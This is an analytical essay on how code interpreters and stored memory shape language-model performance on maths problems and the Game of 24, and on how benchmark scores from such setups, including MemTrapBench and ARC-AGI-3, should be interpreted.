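| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.6 |

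On average, models with code got more answers right but missed more of the reference steps, and the judge preferred the code-free solutions by 52.4 to 47.6. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that code raises accuracy but weakens reasoning.

But the averages combine two different groups of models. More than four fifths of the total gain in accuracy came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, and the judge preferred these two models' solutions with code, though only barely for o4-mini. The other five models gained an average of 1.3 points, and the judge preferred their solutions without code. Going by the judge's preferences, code didn't worsen the arguments of the models that gained most from it. The other two measurements do show a decline, since both models missed slightly more steps with code and Claude's step score fell by 20 points.

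Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also sorted the solutions by the number of tool calls. For most models, the more calls a solution contained, the more often the judge preferred the code-free version and the more reference steps were missing. The length and branching of the code didn't explain this, but the difficulty of the problems might, since models are likely to make more calls on harder problems and would probably write worse arguments on them anyway.

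Models with access to code made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more mistakes in logic, assumptions and strategy, and more of their solutions contained at least one error.

Two of the researchers manually audited 70 solutions, ten from each model. All had correct answers, but the judge had preferred the code-free version and the step-scoring model had found errors. From the solutions that met these criteria, the researchers chose those with the most missing steps. They found myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). This confirms that the problem is real, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers had picked the most suspicious cases.

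They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints". The judge preferred the new solutions to those produced with code but without the added sentence in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost back to the level without code.

The second remedy was training on pairs of solutions with the same results, one with a full argument and one that the model had rewritten to rely on the code's output. The model learned to favour solutions with a full argument. Its accuracy rose to 27.6%, its miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and the judge preferred it in 58.2% of comparisons. Its step score still fell, from 85.9% to 83.3%. The instructions for the bad examples also included suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model may partly have learned to avoid wording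 that a judge rates poorly.

### How well can these measurements capture reasoning?

GPT-5 selected the problems, was one of the models compared, and judged every pair of solutions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues checked its selection against their own on 40 problems. Both human readers agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems for which it had labelled code useful but not sufficient. Code may have been sufficient for some of the rest, in which case a solution that relied on it wouldn't be missing anything. Apart from the audit, they didn't compare GPT-5's preferences between solutions with their own.

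The preferences are modest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each solved about 250 problems, and with so few comparisons a split of 54 to 46 could easily be chance. The results for GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are less likely to be chance, but Claude's preference is in the opposite direction.

Comparison with a reference solution has a different weakness. Most problems have more than one valid solution, so a model that takes another route is marked as missing steps it never needed. Even without code, the models' solutions with right answers lacked 46% of the reference steps. The increase of 2.6 points with code could reflect more gaps, or code could make other routes practical. The step score is even less trustworthy, because it ranks GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5, which solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this ranking to known problems with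 long solutions.

Differences in accuracy can also distort the comparison. With code, o4-mini solved 64% of the problems, compared with 45% without it, and the additional problems were probably harder. Unless each measurement covers only problems that the model solved both with and without code, the comparison puts the version with code at a disadvantage because it solved more.

All three measurements are also based on what a model wrote, which can differ from how it found the answer. A competition problem that asks for a number doesn't clearly ask for a proof, and a person with a computer might also write "a search gives 43" and stop. The study gives good evidence that code leads models to write less complete arguments. Another test would be needed to show that they could no longer produce the full argument on request. Adding one sentence to the prompt partly worked, which suggests that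 GPT-4.1 often could.

### When is a search a proof?

Some brute-force searches prove their result, although Fatahi Bayat and colleagues list brute-force search among the signs of myopia. If a claim concerns a finite set, a correct program can prove or disprove it by checking every member. For example, the Game of 24 solver tries every expression the rules allow, so when it finds no solution for 1, 1, 1, 1, this proves that none exists.

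Checking some cases with a program does not prove a claim that covers infinitely many. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, so a program that stopped there would find no counterexample to the claim that it is always prime. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Claude Opus 4 relied on a check of this kind in one of the audited solutions. The problem asked for a formula for every n from 2 upwards. The model found that 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n worked for 2, 3 and 4, then checked the pattern by computer. The formula is correct, but checking a few cases doesn't prove that it holds for every n.

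Another example from the audit shows how small the gap between a spot check and a proof can be. The task is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash's program tried all 15 pairings for each starting value up to some limit and found sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model's answer was that the search "strongly suggests" there are no others.

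A short argument would have turned this search into a proof. Let n be the smallest number. The largest product that any pair can have is (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. The other two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), or 2n² + 6n + 2. For the two sides to be equal, we need

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20

This simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n can't be greater than 6. Only six sets remain, and the program had presumably checked them all. The solutions are 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5, 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 7, and 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The model had the right program but was missing the three lines of algebra needed to show why the program could stop searching.

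Sometimes the set is finite but a full search is impractical. In one problem, o4-mini had to find the largest number of squares a king can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating any, if it starts in a corner and can never move within its column. The model correctly answered 43, but it justified this limit with a vague appeal to counting and never showed that a search had ruled out longer paths. No search is needed to prove this limit, because every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have 21 squares, so the king can visit at most 22 in the odd ones, for a total of 43. A path of that length would complete the proof.

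PyMath was meant to exclude problems that code alone can settle, and the Game of 24 is one of those problems. If a model's stored solver is correct and covers every case, running it on the Game of 24 skips no part of the justification. The finding about missing steps therefore doesn't apply to that puzzle, though it would matter for a model that stored a spot check and reused it as if it were a proof.

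### What remains when the tool is gone

In their withdrawal test, Koplow and colleagues took the interpreter away from models partway through a task. Training with tools, by contrast, changes a model's weights, so it could make the model better or worse at working without tools.

The clearest harm comes from fine-tuning a model only on solutions that use code. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking this way on Python solutions, its accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. The model kept writing programs even though it could not run them, made up their output and continued from there. When the training data also included plain-text solutions, accuracy without tools fell only to 49.0%, and accuracy with tools was nearly the same as before. Cheng and colleagues report that later reinforcement learning improved the model's performance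 both with and without tools.

Other methods avoid the loss. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) gives separate credit to different parts of a solution, so the model can learn whether calling the tool was worthwhile. Without tools, its models performed as well on standard tests as they had before training.

Fang and Sun (2026) go further in *AdaTIR*, claiming that tool training can move skills into the model. They penalise tool calls, but only in correct answers to problems the model solves fairly often. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, their 7-billion-parameter model made 0.02 calls per problem, down from 0.83 under ordinary tool training, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. With tools forbidden, it beat the ordinarily trained model by up to 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME. This shows that a model that practises without the tool does better without it, but not that training with a tool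 beats training without one, because both models had trained with Python.

Researchers have made that comparison with models that crop and enlarge images. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models with and without these tools, then tested them all without the tools. The scores stayed close throughout, so reinforcement learning itself seems to explain most of the improvement. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that used tools only early in training scored 1.1 points higher than one that never had them, a small difference that might be due to chance.

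*Tool-to-Self* (2026) also found that ordinary tool training carries over to tool-free work only incidentally and unreliably. To produce this transfer deliberately, its method trains the model to predict what a tool would return and gradually takes the tool away. The resulting models did well without tools on 13 benchmarks. However, predicting the effect of enlarging part of an image is very different from predicting the output of a search through thousands of expressions. In addition, none of the mathematical studies compares a model trained with an interpreter to one given the same training in text.

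## Where does a stored solver fail?

A model that runs a stored solver no longer reasons through each puzzle, so it may not detect the solver's errors. The program may contain a bug, the puzzle may be too large for it, or the rules may have changed since the model wrote the program. The model can also lose the program if the memory that holds it deteriorates.

### One bug, repeated

A model that works by hand makes different mistakes on different attempts. A bug in a stored program causes the same mistake every time.

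Rounding can cause such a bug for 3, 3, 8, 8. The solution, as mathspp's *make 24 with 3 3 8 8* gives it, is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which ordinary computer arithmetic evaluates like this:

```
8 / 3             = 2.6666666666666665
3 - 8 / 3         = 0.3333333333333335
8 / (3 - 8 / 3)   = 23.99999999999999
```

The computer keeps 53 binary digits of each number, but 8 ÷ 3 has infinitely many, so the computer rounds it to a value about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ too small. Subtracting that value from 3 gives a result that is too large by the same amount. Because this result is only an eighth the size of 8 ÷ 3, its relative error is eight times as large. Dividing 8 by this result gives an answer about 10⁻¹⁴ below 24. A solver that tests `value == 24` rejects this answer and reports that the puzzle has no solution.

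Either of two small changes fixes the test. *A Brute Force 24 Game Solver in Python* (2020) accepts any result within 10⁻⁹ of the target. This is safe for four numbers up to 13 because every result is a fraction with a denominator of at most 13³ = 2,197, so a wrong result misses 24 by at least 1/2,197, or about 0.0005. Word Aligned's *24 Puzzles* uses exact fractions, which avoid rounding.

The bug is harder to notice than to repair. For 1, 4, 5, 6, the same faulty test rejects 4 ÷ (1 − 5 ÷ 6), which the program computes as slightly above 24, but it accepts a second solution, 6 ÷ (5 ÷ 4 − 1), so the program still solves the puzzle. One missed puzzle in a collection of 1,362 lowers the score by only 0.07 percentage points, and a model that tries its solver on a few examples will probably find nothing wrong.

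Anyone can check an expression that the solver prints, but when it prints nothing, a faulty solver is hard to distinguish from a puzzle that has no solution. The curator in Dynamic Cheatsheet doesn't have the correct answers, so it has little evidence that the program is wrong. One precaution would be to run a second solver, written differently, on every puzzle that the first one fails to solve.

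### More numbers than the solver can handle

For n numbers, a brute-force search has up to

n! × 4ⁿ⁻¹ × C(n − 1)

expressions to try. This is the formula behind the 7,680 expressions for four numbers. C(n − 1), the number of ways to place the brackets, is a Catalan number, from the series 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, 132, 429. Going from four numbers to five multiplies the total by 56, and the next three steps multiply it by 72, 88 and 104.

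Many of these expressions are the same sum written differently, such as a + b − c and a − c + b. *Number of inequivalent expressions involving n operands*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), counts each group of equivalent expressions once. The times below assume a program that checks a million expressions per second.

| Numbers | Brute-force expressions | Time for all of them | Truly different expressions |
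|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7,680 | under 0.01 seconds | 1,170 |
| 5 | 430,080 | 0.4 seconds | 27,142 |
| 6 | 30,965,760 | 31 seconds | 793,002 |
| 7 | 2,724,986,880 | 45 minutes | 27,914,126 |
| 8 | 283,398,635,520 | 3.3 days | 1,150,212,810 |

With a 60-second limit, like the one in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, a solver could finish a full search for six numbers but not for seven. A full search is the worst case, because a solver stops at the first solution, and eight small numbers can usually make 24 in many ways. The limit on a full search matters when solutions are rare, as with a large target, or when there are none.

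The brute-force solver recomputes what 7 and 8 can make (15, 56, 1, −1, 7/8 and 8/7) each time a new ordering puts them side by side. A faster solver computes the values for every group of numbers once, starting with pairs, and stores them. To find the values for a larger group, it splits the group in two in every possible way and combines the stored values of the parts.

The last step can be shorter still. When the program has split all the numbers into two groups, it takes each value the smaller group can make and calculates what the other group must make to reach 24. If the value is 8, for example, the other group must make 3, 16, 32, −16, 192 or 1/3. The program then looks these up in its stored results, much as a practised player works backwards from the target.

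For eight numbers, the combinations and look-ups total at most about 620 million steps, roughly 450 times fewer than brute force, which takes ten minutes instead of 3.3 days. But the program has to store up to 220 million values for the groups of seven alone.

Nothing in the stored solver shows the model this method. If the program runs out of time, the interpreter reports only the timeout. The model then has to work out that the search repeats itself, decide what to store and write new code, which is the kind of thinking the stored solver had made unnecessary. Models can do this, and the one in *R1-Code-Interpreter* replaced a search that was too slow for its block puzzle. But a memory that recommends brute force and records 99 successful uses might encourage a model to run the same program again. Suzgun and colleagues used only four-number puzzles, so GPT-4o never faced this problem.

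Better algorithms have limits too. *Arithmetic Expression Construction* (Alcock, Asif et al., 2020) proves that deciding whether n given numbers can be combined to reach a target is NP-complete for many sets of operations. A proposed answer is therefore easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case as n grows.

### The old method under new rules

A solver that is correct for the puzzle it was written for can also be wrong for the next one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar failure in *MemTrapBench*. They gave models a history of earlier exchanges, then asked a question for which the method, rule or belief in that history was misleading.

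In one case, the history contains Game of 24 puzzles that use only the four basic operations. The new puzzle, 4, 1, 1, 1, can't be solved with those operations, but it can be solved with a factorial, since 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found this answer without the history but kept trying basic operations when the history was in its prompt.

In another case, the numbers are 0, 2, 2, 8. Without the history, the model answered 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!), which works because 0! is 1. With the history, the model wrote that (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0 equals 24, although it equals 32.

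The benchmark has 1,050 cases of four kinds:

- "Cognitive bias" (350 cases) repeats a method that worked before and then asks a question that needs a different one. The puzzles above belong here.
- "Task boundary" (350) sets strict rules for one job and then asks for something simpler, such as a voltage as a plain number after a history that required XML, a structured file format.
- "Safety" (200) plants a false belief, often as a rule of a game or simulation, and then asks about the real world.
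- "Trauma" (150) contains abuse from the user for an answer that is usually correct, then a question to which it is the right answer.

Wang and colleagues wrote the starting ideas by hand, and GPT-5.4 expanded them into conversations of 18 to 40 turns. Reviewers checked that each final question made sense by itself. GPT-5.2 marked the answers, mostly for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The table shows two models' scores out of 100 with no memory, with the full history, and with four systems that store and retrieve parts of it.

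| Memory | Gemini 3 Flash, cognitive bias | Gemini 3 Flash, all four kinds | Qwen3-30B, cognitive bias | Qwen3-30B, all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 85.2 | 63.2 | 81.8 |
| Full history | 44.4 | 60.7 | 50.9 | 71.0 |
| LightMem | 65.5 | 70.1 | 56.6 | 70.1 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 60.7 | 50.1 | 64.9 |
| SimpleMem | 46.7 | 54.7 | 47.2 | 62.9 |
| EverMemOS | 54.2 | 71.2 | 48.8 | 66.5 |

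Every kind of memory lowered the average by at least ten points. On a set of task-boundary cases, the score was 92.3 without memory, 94.4 with a harmless history and 31.1 with the misleading one, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the drop. Wang and colleagues also ran the harmless-history control for the trauma cases but don't report one for cognitive bias.

The benchmark consists entirely of cases in which memory misleads, so it can't measure how often this happens in normal use. In the Game of 24 cases, nothing in the final question permits factorials, and under the usual rules "no solution" is the right answer for both puzzles. The history for 0, 2, 2, 8 includes eight puzzles that the assistant said it couldn't solve. One of them, 2, 1, 2, 2, is easy with a factorial: (2 + 2)! × (2 − 1). A model could reasonably conclude from this that factorials don't count. Wang and colleagues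 reply that the model does use factorials when it has no history. This shows that the history changed the model's behaviour, but not that the change was a mistake, although the false equation is wrong under any rules.

These histories contain earlier answers, not programs. A stored solver wouldn't produce a false equation, but it would report that 4, 1, 1, 1 has no solution. The model might trust that result more than its own failed attempts because the search was complete. Adding factorials to the program also takes more than one extra line. A factorial applies to a single number and can be repeated, as in (3!)! = 720, so there are infinitely many possible expressions. The programmer has to choose a limit, and a search that finds nothing then rules out only the expressions within that limit.

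People also stick to methods that have worked. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they can get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems that this method solved, Luchins gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. The same method works, but 23 − 3 is much quicker. Most of the people who had practised the long method used it anyway, while people without the practice usually saw the short one. He then gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 and asked for 25. The long method gives 42 and only 28 − 3 works, but many of the practised people failed to solve it.

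Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, and Wang and colleagues name it in the prompt they used to generate cognitive-bias cases. The 20-unit problem hardly matters for a stored solver, since a computer can use the longer method with almost no extra computation. The 25-unit problem is the closer parallel, and it is a fairer test than 4, 1, 1, 1 because the rules stay the same and a solution clearly exists.

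Luchins had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, which helped some but not all of them. Wang and colleagues propose a similar warning, a prompt called AdaptiveMem. It tells the model to work out the task from the latest question alone and to keep only the earlier material that clearly applies. On 200 cases, it raised Gemini's scores by 11 to 15 points and Qwen's by 3 to 4, without lowering scores on an ordinary memory test. However, the prompt describes the benchmark's four kinds of case by name, which gives the model a good idea of what to expect.

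Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *MemAdapter*, developed a more elaborate remedy. Their main concern is sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's earlier views against the evidence. The method has three steps:

1. For each memory, the model imagines other tasks in which the memory might come up and notes what it could and couldn't support in each.
2. The model compares these notes with the actual question and writes an instruction for how far each memory may influence the answer.
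3. It answers and records a source for each main part of the answer, then checks that the sources support it and that no memory went beyond its instruction.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems, this raised the MemTrapBench score for fixed reasoning from 3.3–3.9 out of 5 to about 4.2. Self-ReCheck, a simpler method that filters out unnecessary memories, scored within 0.1 points of that in two of the systems and within 0.4 in all five.

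For a stored solver, the first step might produce a note that the program covers four operations and uses each number exactly once. A model that read this note would be more likely to notice a change of rules. But Ning and colleagues tested the method on memories of conversations, so their results don't show whether it works for programs.

### Bad entries in memory

In Dynamic Cheatsheet, mistakes tended to occur in groups of similar questions. According to Suzgun and colleagues, a method stored in memory can fix a whole group if it is good or spoil it if it is faulty. All the questions in the Game of 24 test form one such group, so one stored program could add 80 points, and a faulty one could have done great damage.

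Even a good entry may be lost. If the curator writes only that earlier content was "preserved", the next prompt contains that remark instead of the content, including any solver. A partial loss could be harder to notice. If the curator shortened an exact-fraction solver by replacing the fractions with ordinary division, the program would still run but would miss the solution to 3, 3, 8, 8.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this gradual or sudden loss of detail "context collapse" and avoids it by changing individual entries instead of rewriting everything. It says the loss is most serious for tasks that depend on many specific rules and exceptions. One short program is easier to copy than many such rules, and GPT-4o's solver lasted through its hundred puzzles.

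Rewriting can also make a memory worse as it grows. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that models group unrelated experiences together and draw lessons that are too broad or too narrow. Each rewrite then builds on the errors in the previous one. In one comparison, accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote its memory in place, 50.0% when it could only add to its memory, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records of its attempts.

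Raw records aren't always better. When Suzgun and colleagues put all earlier questions and answers into the prompt, GPT-4o solved 13.3% of the 2024 AIME problems. It solved 20.0% at baseline and 40.0% with retrieval and curation. As with raw retrieval on the Game of 24, raw records probably help only if enough of them are right and the model can identify which ones apply.

*Tree-of-Experience* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that several memory systems did worse on the Game of 24 than no memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the puzzles with a tree search in text, first without memory and then with different kinds of memory added to the same search.

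| Memory added to the search | Correct (%) | Model calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 51.7 |
| Mem0 | 58.4 | 53.8 |
| MemRL | 61.6 | 51.2 |
| ReMe | 61.1 | 53.0 |
| Tree-of-Experience | 85.3 | 11.0 |

Mem0 retrieves stored material that resembles the current problem. MemRL summarises each attempt and tracks how useful the summary has been, and ReMe looks for patterns in successes and failures. All three lowered the score by 3 to 7 points. On about a hundred puzzles, differences of this size could be due to chance. But Mem0 and MemRL also did worse than no memory in all twelve comparisons on the team's other task, using news reports to predict how Chinese industries would perform on the stock market.

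Deng and colleagues' system, Tree-of-Experience, stores solved positions instead of general lessons. From 1, 1, 10, 12, a player can add the ones to reach 2, 10, 12, and those three numbers add up to 24. The system stores this sum under 2, 10, 12. If another puzzle leads to the same three numbers, the model can reuse the ending without searching for it, which explains the drop in model calls.

Before the system stores a continuation, a separate program checks its arithmetic and its use of the numbers, and the system rejects any continuation that fails. The gain may therefore come as much from this check as from the tree. A similar check on a stored solver's output would catch any wrong expression, but it would not find a solution that the solver had missed.

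## What does a score mean when one program answers every question?

GPT-4o solved 99 of 100 Game of 24 puzzles with a stored solver, running much the same program nearly every time. It had to find the method only once, so the score is strong evidence that the program works but much weaker evidence that the model can come up with such programs.

### How many questions are a hundred puzzles worth?

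Suppose that the scores on n questions all have the same variance σ², and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Here ρ measures how far two questions tend to go right or wrong together from one run of the test to another. The variance of the average score is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

For m independent questions it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would measure the average equally well:

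m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | What 100 questions are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the same idea to tests of language models. Many tests contain clusters of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. His clustered standard error adds a term to the ordinary one for every pair of questions in the same cluster. The term is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it. If the scores in a cluster always move together, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

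The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test therefore measures a score only about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would.

When one solver answers a hundred puzzles, the answers form a single cluster, and Miller's formula for the clustered standard error doesn't work. For a score of 99%, the ordinary standard error is 1.0 point, but the clustered one is 0.1 because the deviations from the average cancel. The 0.1 is meaningless, since one cluster gives no information about how much clusters differ. Estimating ρ requires several runs, each starting from an empty memory, but Suzgun and colleagues report one score per condition.

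We can still roughly estimate the range with two crude models. In the first, half of all runs find a solver and score 99%, while the other half work by hand and score 10%. This gives a ρ of about 0.8, so the hundred puzzles are equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones. The second is the earlier rough calculation, which assumes a 19% chance per puzzle of writing a solver and no misses afterwards. Runs then differ only in how long the first success takes, and the hundred puzzles are equivalent to roughly 18 independent ones.

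The second model seems to fit GPT-4o better, since GPT-4o found a solver under both kinds of curated memory. But two successes in two runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of success as low as 16% per run. Claude found no solver under either kind.

The score does measure reliability on this task well. Even with the solver in memory, the model can copy the code wrongly, enter the wrong numbers or garble the answer on any puzzle. If these slips are independent, a score of 99 out of 100 implies that the chance of solving the next puzzle of the same kind is between about 94.5% and 99.97%. Someone who just wants such puzzles solved needs only this estimate.

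Another thousand puzzles in the same run would narrow that range, but we would learn almost nothing more about how often GPT-4o finds a solver. Miller suggests reducing noise by having a model answer each question several times. If the model has a memory, each repeat requires restarting the whole test, because a second answer in the same run would draw on the same stored program. Scores can vary widely between runs even without a memory. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such statistics, a model's scores on two tests with random sampling can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

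### When the order of the questions matters

The order of the questions would affect a model's expected score if the model keeps notes between questions, but not if it answers each one independently. With notes, its answer to the fiftieth question depends on what it wrote down after the first forty-nine.

The score also depends on the length of the test. Under the second crude model, GPT-4o would average about 63% on a test of ten puzzles, 96% on a hundred and 99.6% on a thousand. Its ability is the same in all three cases, but the early misses make up a smaller share of a longer test.

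Suzgun and colleagues suggest that putting related questions early might speed up learning, and that a model might do best by starting with simple or typical problems, but they don't report testing this. In the Game of 24, where the same program suits every puzzle, the order probably matters little, though it could affect whether a bug is found. Suppose the stored solver has the rounding error that makes it miss the solution to 3, 3, 8, 8. If that puzzle comes first, the program fails immediately, which gives the model a reason to look for the fault. If it comes last, after 99 successes, the model may accept the program's incorrect result that there is no solution.

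Question order could have a much larger effect on a mixed test. If ten questions of one kind come in a row, the model can use what it stored after the first to answer the other nine, but if they are scattered among hundreds of others, a curator with a word limit may delete the entry before the model can reuse it.

A score with notes isn't comparable with a score without them, even on identical questions, because it averages over stages of learning as well as over questions. Suzgun and colleagues plot accuracy as a running total, which shows GPT-4o's sudden change on the Game of 24 but mixes the early failures into every later point. Separate scores for the first and last ten questions would be easier to interpret. A tester could also run the questions in several random orders and report the spread of scores, or let the model practise on one set and then freeze its memory before testing it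 on another, so that the order of the test questions no longer matters.

### With and without tools

Scores are similarly hard to compare when only some models can run code. When OpenAI announced o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME with a Python interpreter and 92.7% without tools. It cautioned against comparing the scores with Python to those of models that had no tools.

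Comparing o4-mini's scores with and without Python is fair, and shows that Python removed most of its remaining errors. Comparing its 99.5% with Python to another model's score without tools would mix the effect of Python with the difference between the models. The AIME is especially prone to this problem because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program can solve some of the problems by trying all cases.

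By late 2026 the most prominent example was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, so 70% doesn't mean that a model finished 70% of the games. In November ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both scores.

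Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that the adapted setup lets the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the same two setups in more detail, based on tests of the previous model. On the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. On the adapted one, its hidden reasoning also stays available, and the system condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Even at the lowest setting for reasoning effort, "none", it scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, compared with 35.2% on the standard one.

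So the sources attribute the gap to what the model can remember during a game, not to code. An experiment reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) supports this. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games nearly tripled and its output fell to about a sixth.

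Code can matter a great deal on this test too, but in other setups. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, check its predictions against what had happened, and plan inside it. That gives three results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, all with the same weights:

| Setup | Score (%) |
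|---|---|
| Official setup, no tools | 13.3 |
| Reasoning kept, old messages summarised | 38.3 |
| Game rules written as a program and tested | 95.35 |

For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The increase from 38.3 to 95.35 doesn't measure only what code adds, because Zeng and colleagues also used a higher reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

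In a separate trial, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a navigation program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. In longer runs, it built small libraries for a single game. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter. GPT-4o's 99% on the Game of 24 is also a combined result.

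The right setup depends on what the reader wants to know. OpenAI argues for the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that official scores use one standardised approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. The choice can change the ranking. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them.

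A similar label for the Game of 24 result would state that GPT-4o had a code interpreter and a curated memory and answered a hundred puzzles of one type in sequence. Readers could then see why the 99% score and the 10% baseline measure different things.

### How to separate improvement from substitution

Labels show what a model had available, but finding out which part of it produced the answers takes experiments that change one thing at a time. GPT-4o's weights stay fixed throughout, so "improvement" here has to mean that its notes help it work problems out, beyond giving it a program to run.

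| Change to the test | If the notes improve reasoning | If the program is a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the program, keep the other notes | Score stays well above 19% | Score falls to about 19% |
| Keep all the notes, remove the interpreter | Score stays well above 10% | Score falls to about 10% |
| Empty the memory, add an instruction to write a solver | Score falls well short of 99% | Score comes close to 99% |
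| Change a rule | Model notices and revises the program | Model runs the old program and trusts it |
| Add more numbers | Model writes a faster search | Model reruns the old program until time runs out |
| Switch to a different task | Notes raise the score above the empty-memory level | Notes make no difference |

Under both explanations, emptying the memory would lower the score to its empty-memory level, because everything the model gained is in that text, so this test can't separate them. Deleting only the code is more informative, but the remaining notes on the Game of 24 recommend brute force, and GPT-4o could follow that advice and write a new solver. A high score would then show that the hint was enough. The tester has to record whether each answer used code and freeze the memory so that a new solver doesn't carry over.

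Berlot-Attwell and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy alone can't show whether a library of stored functions helps, because a weak model may fail with an excellent library and a strong model may succeed while ignoring a useless library. They recommend making the smallest possible change and checking what the model reuses.

One test is to let the model keep its solver but not run it, so it has to work by hand. If the model learned something about searching from its notes, such as working backwards from 24, it should beat its old score. When Koplow and colleagues took the interpreter away in the circuit task, two smaller models fell to chance, as we would expect if the program was substituting for reasoning. The Game of 24 would be a less demanding test.

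One of the controls missing from *Dynamic Cheatsheet* is asking the model to write code. The results of Suzgun and Kalai and of Katz and colleagues suggest that the programs substitute for reasoning, but neither team used GPT-4o with the same prompts. A direct comparison would require only one extra sentence in the prompt and a hundred puzzles.

A test that changes the puzzle's rules must state the new rule explicitly, and the change must require more than a small edit to the stored program. Changing the target from 24 to 36 would be too easy, since the model need only edit one number. Letting the player join digits is better. Under the usual rules 1, 1, 1, 2 has no solution, but with joined digits 12 × (1 + 1) makes 24, and the old program would never find it. The model should also face the same puzzles with an empty memory. If it does better that way, as models did in MemTrapBench, the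 stored method is hurting its performance.

**Enlarging the problem.** Seven or eight numbers would be enough if the puzzles have rare solutions or none, so the old program can't pass by finding an answer early. An empty-memory control is useful here too, because writing a faster search is hard, and a failure with the notes means little if the model also fails without them.

The tester could give GPT-4o its notes from the Game of 24 and ask it to schedule a set of meetings in one day. The stored program can't help with scheduling, so any gain would have to come from something else in the notes. The equation puzzles would be a poor choice for this test because GPT-4o already solves 88% of them with an empty memory, which leaves little room for improvement.

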